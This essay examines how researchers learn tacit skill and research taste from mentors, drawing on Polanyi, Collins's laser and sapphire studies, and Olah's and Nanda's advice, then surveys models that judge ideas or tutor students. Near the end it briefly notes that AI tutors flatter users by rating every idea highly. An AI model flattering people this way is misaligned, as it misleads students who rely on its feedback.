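Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). His standard example is a cyclist, who keeps their balance without being able to explain how and may even believe a wrong explanation. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi argued that skilled people rely on many small movements and clues while attending to something else. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

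Polanyi thought that much of science depends on skills that teachers cannot fully put into words. Medical students can memorise symptoms from a textbook, but he believed that they could learn to recognise the disease in a patient only by practising under a teacher. Instructions always leave something out, he argued, but a skill can still be taught because the pupil can discover what the teacher could not say.

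Polanyi also thought this kind of learning requires trust. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he writes that an apprentice picks up hidden rules, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself", but only by imitating the master uncritically. If so, it is hard to judge a teacher while learning from them.

Polanyi's examples are better evidence that people learn skills through practice than that they need teachers. Most cyclists learn by trying and falling. A medical student with thousands of scans and confirmed diagnoses might learn to read scans with very little help. Teachers should matter most where mistakes take a long time to show.

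The best-known evidence that scientists need personal contact comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins (not Randall Collins). In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins reports that several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, and none had succeeded. Laboratories succeeded after their staff visited or phoned one with a working laser, or after someone moved between the two. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

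One reason lasers built from a circuit diagram failed was that the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long. According to Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, people working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one like it.

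The experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found electrodes of that shape impossible to make. Another British group filed theirs roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked.

Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Harry Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

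The study is better evidence for the value of personal contact than for the value of eminent teachers, because visitors needed someone who had built a laser. But the British laboratory that helped the others most was also the most advanced, and Collins thought it shared freely because it had the least to fear from them. Eminent researchers may sometimes be better teachers because they, too, have less to fear from sharing what they know.

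He admitted that he had picked an unusually suitable case, a new experimental field in which few people had learned the skills as students. Later articles also gave more detail. One included scale drawings and part numbers, though an American group using it began by phoning its authors.

Experiments on language models are easier to copy than lasers. A published program that runs has to include every setting, even those its authors didn't realize mattered, whereas a laser's circuit diagram can omit the length of a wire. But the program usually won't show which versions failed or why its authors chose that problem over others.

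### Rating ten ideas

Choosing well is a matter of research taste, and small differences in taste compound. If a project needs five good decisions in a row, a researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time will get all five right 59% of the time. A researcher who gets each one right 70% of the time will get all five right 17% of the time.

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) explains that taste is hard to acquire because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher learns how good their choices were only a few times a year. In his first exercise, students list their ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss any ratings they still disagree with after thinking them over. The mentor's ratings are less reliable than experimental results, but a student can get ten of them in an hour.

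Olah also suggests watching what happens when other people try one of your ideas, interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and asking where your community's taste has been wrong. Only the ratings and the interviews require access to other researchers.

Neel Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he writes that mentors can speed up this learning by providing "supervised data", meaning examples with answers. He tells students to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to find out why whenever they are wrong. Without a prediction, students can easily hear an answer and believe they would have given it themselves.

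The invented ratings below show what a student could learn. The last column shows how valuable each idea would turn out to be after months of work, which neither the teacher nor the student knows.

| Idea | Student | Mentor | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known result on a newer model | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Test a published lie detector on new kinds of lie | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Compare a fashionable tool with a simple one | 3 | 8 | 8 |
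| Read a model's reasoning on tasks it failed | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Find out why a model refuses a harmless request | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Explain everything a large model does | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Write a complete theory of deception | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Invent a new way to train models | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Prove a theorem about a simple agent | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Prove when two programs will cooperate | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The student's ratings are off by 3 points on average and the mentor's by 1.2. The mentor marks down three projects that are too big to finish and marks up four that would give an answer within weeks. By asking why, the student might learn to prefer questions that a small experiment can settle, and could then apply that preference to ideas the mentor has never seen.

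The mentor also dislikes mathematics and underrates both theorems by 5 points, while the student was off by only 1 point on each. A student who learns to match the mentor exactly will become a better judge of ideas overall but a much worse judge of theorems. The student can't tell from the mentor's ratings which of these lessons is the mistake.

A student who gets better at predicting the mentor's answers, as with Barnett and Soares's objections, has shown only that they have learned what the mentor thinks. To find out whether the mentor is right, someone has to try a few of the ideas the mentor rejected.

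A second mentor from a group that values mathematics would help, because the two mentors would disagree about the theorems and the student would know what to examine more closely. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah similarly recommends stating the best case for a neighbouring school's view and working out why you agree or disagree. He thinks people's taste depends heavily on their advisers and collaborators. If every available mentor belongs to the same school, their shared mistakes will be hard to see.

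Some researchers think students should listen less to senior researchers. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, told Olah that he had made most of his mistakes by listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we seldom hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all, but pointed out that students could use this advice as a reason to ignore it.

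There is little evidence that the exercises work. Olah believes they helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but he calls himself "hardly an expert".

### Knowing when a result is finished

Beginners also have to learn when they have enough evidence to stop. According to Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process*, researchers need more evidence than it takes to convince themselves, because readers are more sceptical and have not seen the months of experiments behind the belief. He tells researchers to look for other explanations of their results, compare their method with strong simple ones, and start writing early, since people often notice a missing experiment only when they try to describe what they found.

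Nanda separates this from learning what a conference will accept. People who aim for acceptance from the start may choose questions that look good or evidence that reviewers like. A mentor who teaches a student what reviewers want may help the student's career without improving the research.

These standards are easy to write down but harder to apply to one's own work. A student might run three checks and feel finished, until a mentor reads the draft and thinks of a fourth. Zuckerman's laureates said working beside a master had raised their standards. A book can sometimes raise standards too, as reading Jaynes seems to have done for Yudkowsky.

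### Confidence in a result nobody can repeat

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Harry Collins, 2001) describes a case in which scientists gained confidence from a visit before they gained the skill. For about 20 years, a Moscow laboratory had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Physicists measure this with a number called Q. The Russians had found values of up to 400 million. Nobody in the West had got beyond about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

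In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high value in either place, but the Glasgow team had seen how carefully the Russians worked and was now sure the Russians were right. The team kept trying through months of failure, and still believed the physicist after he told them that the crystal he had left behind was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and they measured a value above 100 million.

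Without that trust they might well have given up. But the same trust would have kept them working for months on a false result. Confidence improves research only when the idea behind it is sound, a distinction Randall Collins does not make in his account of emotional energy. Confidence may help a career either way, at least for a while. Nanda thinks that new researchers usually become sure of their ideas well before they become good at choosing them, and that seeing an exciting idea fail can be useful.

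### Contacts, jobs and money

Contacts improve research when they lead to someone who knows how to do the work. In Collins's study of the TEA laser, 11 of the 12 exchanges that helped a laboratory build one drew on an earlier connection or an acquaintance. One of the 11 came about because a man had been best man at a wedding. The other exchange began with a letter to a stranger and looked fragile at first.

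A job offer is mainly a career benefit. A famous mentor's reference may decide which of two equally good candidates gets the job, but this does not by itself improve anyone's research. The job can later improve the research of the person hired by giving them better colleagues and more computing power, as Olah's job at Google did.

Money buys the time and computing power that some experiments require, but it does not improve a researcher's judgment. It can also limit a student's choices. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) states that funding often comes with topics the supervisor has already chosen, so students must drop their own interests or work without guidance. Olah has met doctoral students who change their ideas to make them acceptable to their adviser. He thinks this produces compromises instead of good ideas and keeps students from developing their own taste.

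### Beliefs about danger and timing

Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers inherit their teachers' beliefs about how dangerous AI is or how soon it will surpass people. Some clearly didn't, since Christiano was writing about alignment before he worked with Vazirani, and Shah went to his advisers at CHAI because he was concerned about AI safety.

A student can absorb a forecast without discussing it. Suppose a mentor expects AI to overtake human researchers within three years. The mentor might rate a ten-year mathematical project 2 out of 10, however good the mathematics is. A student who learns to predict such ratings has learned to choose projects as if the forecast were true. The student will do more useful work if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, everyone the mentor trained may neglect the same good projects.

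A student could separate a mentor's opinion of an idea from the mentor's forecast of AI progress by asking how the mentor would rate the idea if advanced AI were another thirty years away. If the rating would be much higher, the disagreement is about forecasting, and the student can look for evidence on that elsewhere. Sharing a mentor's beliefs may help someone get hired by the mentor's friends, whether or not the beliefs are true.

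### How much the guides can teach

Alignment researchers have published an unusual amount of advice on how to do research. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page lists 27 posts, though a few are off topic. The list includes Paul Christiano's account of his methodology, Mark Xu's advice on theoretical research, Ethan Perez's tips for experiments, and a research journal by Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso. There are also coding courses such as ARENA, which Nanda recommends to people who need the technical basics.

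Whether such material can replace a teacher depends on why the knowledge was not in print. In his article on sapphire, Harry Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person. The last column of the table below applies his list to alignment research.

| Collins's name for it | What a visitor learns | What might replace the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Tricks that experts keep back, or that a journal has no room for | A frank guide or a long appendix |
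| Mismatched salience | Things the expert didn't think to mention and the visitor didn't know to ask | Questions on a forum |
| Ostensive | Things that are easier to show than to describe | A recording of someone at work |
| Unrecognised | Habits that matter without either person knowing it | Running the expert's own code |
| Uncognised | Abilities nobody can explain, like speaking one's own language grammatically | Perhaps only long practice among skilled people |

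Nanda has published recordings of himself doing research, which cover some of what a visitor would see. He also gives rules that anyone can follow. One is that a researcher who has learned nothing new in five hours should probably try a different approach, and after two days should consider a different project. A beginner can follow this rule and still misjudge whether they have learned anything, which is the gap Polanyi described. Nanda says he isn't sure how to teach people to design good experiments except through experience.

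In April 2022, Peter Barnett published a guide called *How to become an AI safety researcher*, and a few months later he joined the team that Soares was mentoring at MIRI. He therefore already knew more about the available advice than most newcomers, but he came to believe that the team had gained an understanding nobody could get from MIRI's publications alone. This is only one person's view. MIRI also kept much of its work secret, so some of what he learned could probably have been written down but was withheld.

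Researchers have already written down much of what students learn from teachers besides stated ideas, and code and video convey some of what prose leaves out. Feedback on the student's own work is the hardest part to replace, because a written guide can't identify the experiment missing from a particular draft.

### Training models to judge ideas

An AI model can read the draft, so it matters how good its judgment is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch also tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and that none of them met its standard for employees.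 A model with poor judgment could mislead a student who relied on it. If the model often missed the most important finding in a draft, for example, the student might learn to miss such findings too.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested taste more directly by giving six models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in choosing what to cite and 18% in matching the ideas. They could identify the subjects and methods a community was working on, but rarely its specific plans. The test measures whether models share researchers' taste, which is not always the same as having good taste, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

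Other researchers have tried to train models to have better taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to predict which papers would have more impact, and that also worked on papers from later years and in fields it had not trained on. It still did better when the papers being compared had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so it was not just recognising famous names. A second model, which learned from the first one's judgments, proposed ideas that looked more promising than those of other strong models. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) lists related attempts, including one that used how quickly papers gather citations.

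A model that learns from citations is like the student who copies the mentor's column, with the whole field as the mentor. If the field undervalues theorems, the model will underrate them too. Learning from the results of experiments avoids this problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, labeled by which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Combined with a tool that looks up papers, the model picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

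*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took the same approach with smaller models and 11,488 pairs, and also trained the models to explain their choices. The explanations could be more useful to a student than the choices, because a student can apply a good reason to the next idea. But this training works only where a benchmark can show which idea was better. It would not help much with the questions mentors disagree about most, such as whether interpretability will make AI systems safer.

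### Models in place of mentors

Newcomers can already use models as tutors. *METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) presents one designed to take undergraduates from an idea to a paper. The tutor works out which stage a project has reached, searches the literature and checks the method. On 90 requests for help, language-model judges preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 71% of the time and to GPT-5's 54%. Much stronger models have since come out, and the comparison does not show whether students who used METIS became better researchers. The tutor's faults included searching too early and misjudging the stage a student was at, which a human mentor might also do.

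Flattery is a more basic problem. A mentor who gives every idea an 8 doesn't teach the student which ideas are good. In 2025 Nanda advised students to tell the model that someone else had written their work and wanted harsh criticism. He wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he credits as a co-author, after giving it a long voice memo and many of his earlier posts. A student could similarly give a model Nanda's posts and ask it to predict what he would say about an idea. This would be quick and cheap, but it would reproduce his past opinions, including any he has since dropped.

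Researchers disagree about how early students should rely on models. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that students start by choosing questions, reading the core literature, running methods and interpreting results without AI, until they can do this work alone and judge it critically. Nanda encourages beginners to use models heavily from their first month, but tells them not to copy a model's code while they are learning to write their own. The cautious approach makes more sense for taste than for coding, because students usually notice quickly when a program fails but may take months to realize that they chose a bad problem.

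Zheng (2026), in *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI*, expects human mentors to concentrate on judgment, ethics and the design of research that uses AI as models do more of the technical work. She also wants students who are comfortable with AI to teach it to their seniors. If models become good judges of ideas too, people may need an eminent mentor less for learning and more for introductions and references. A student can use a model to find a missing experiment, but employers are unlikely to give a model's recommendation as much weight as Olah's.
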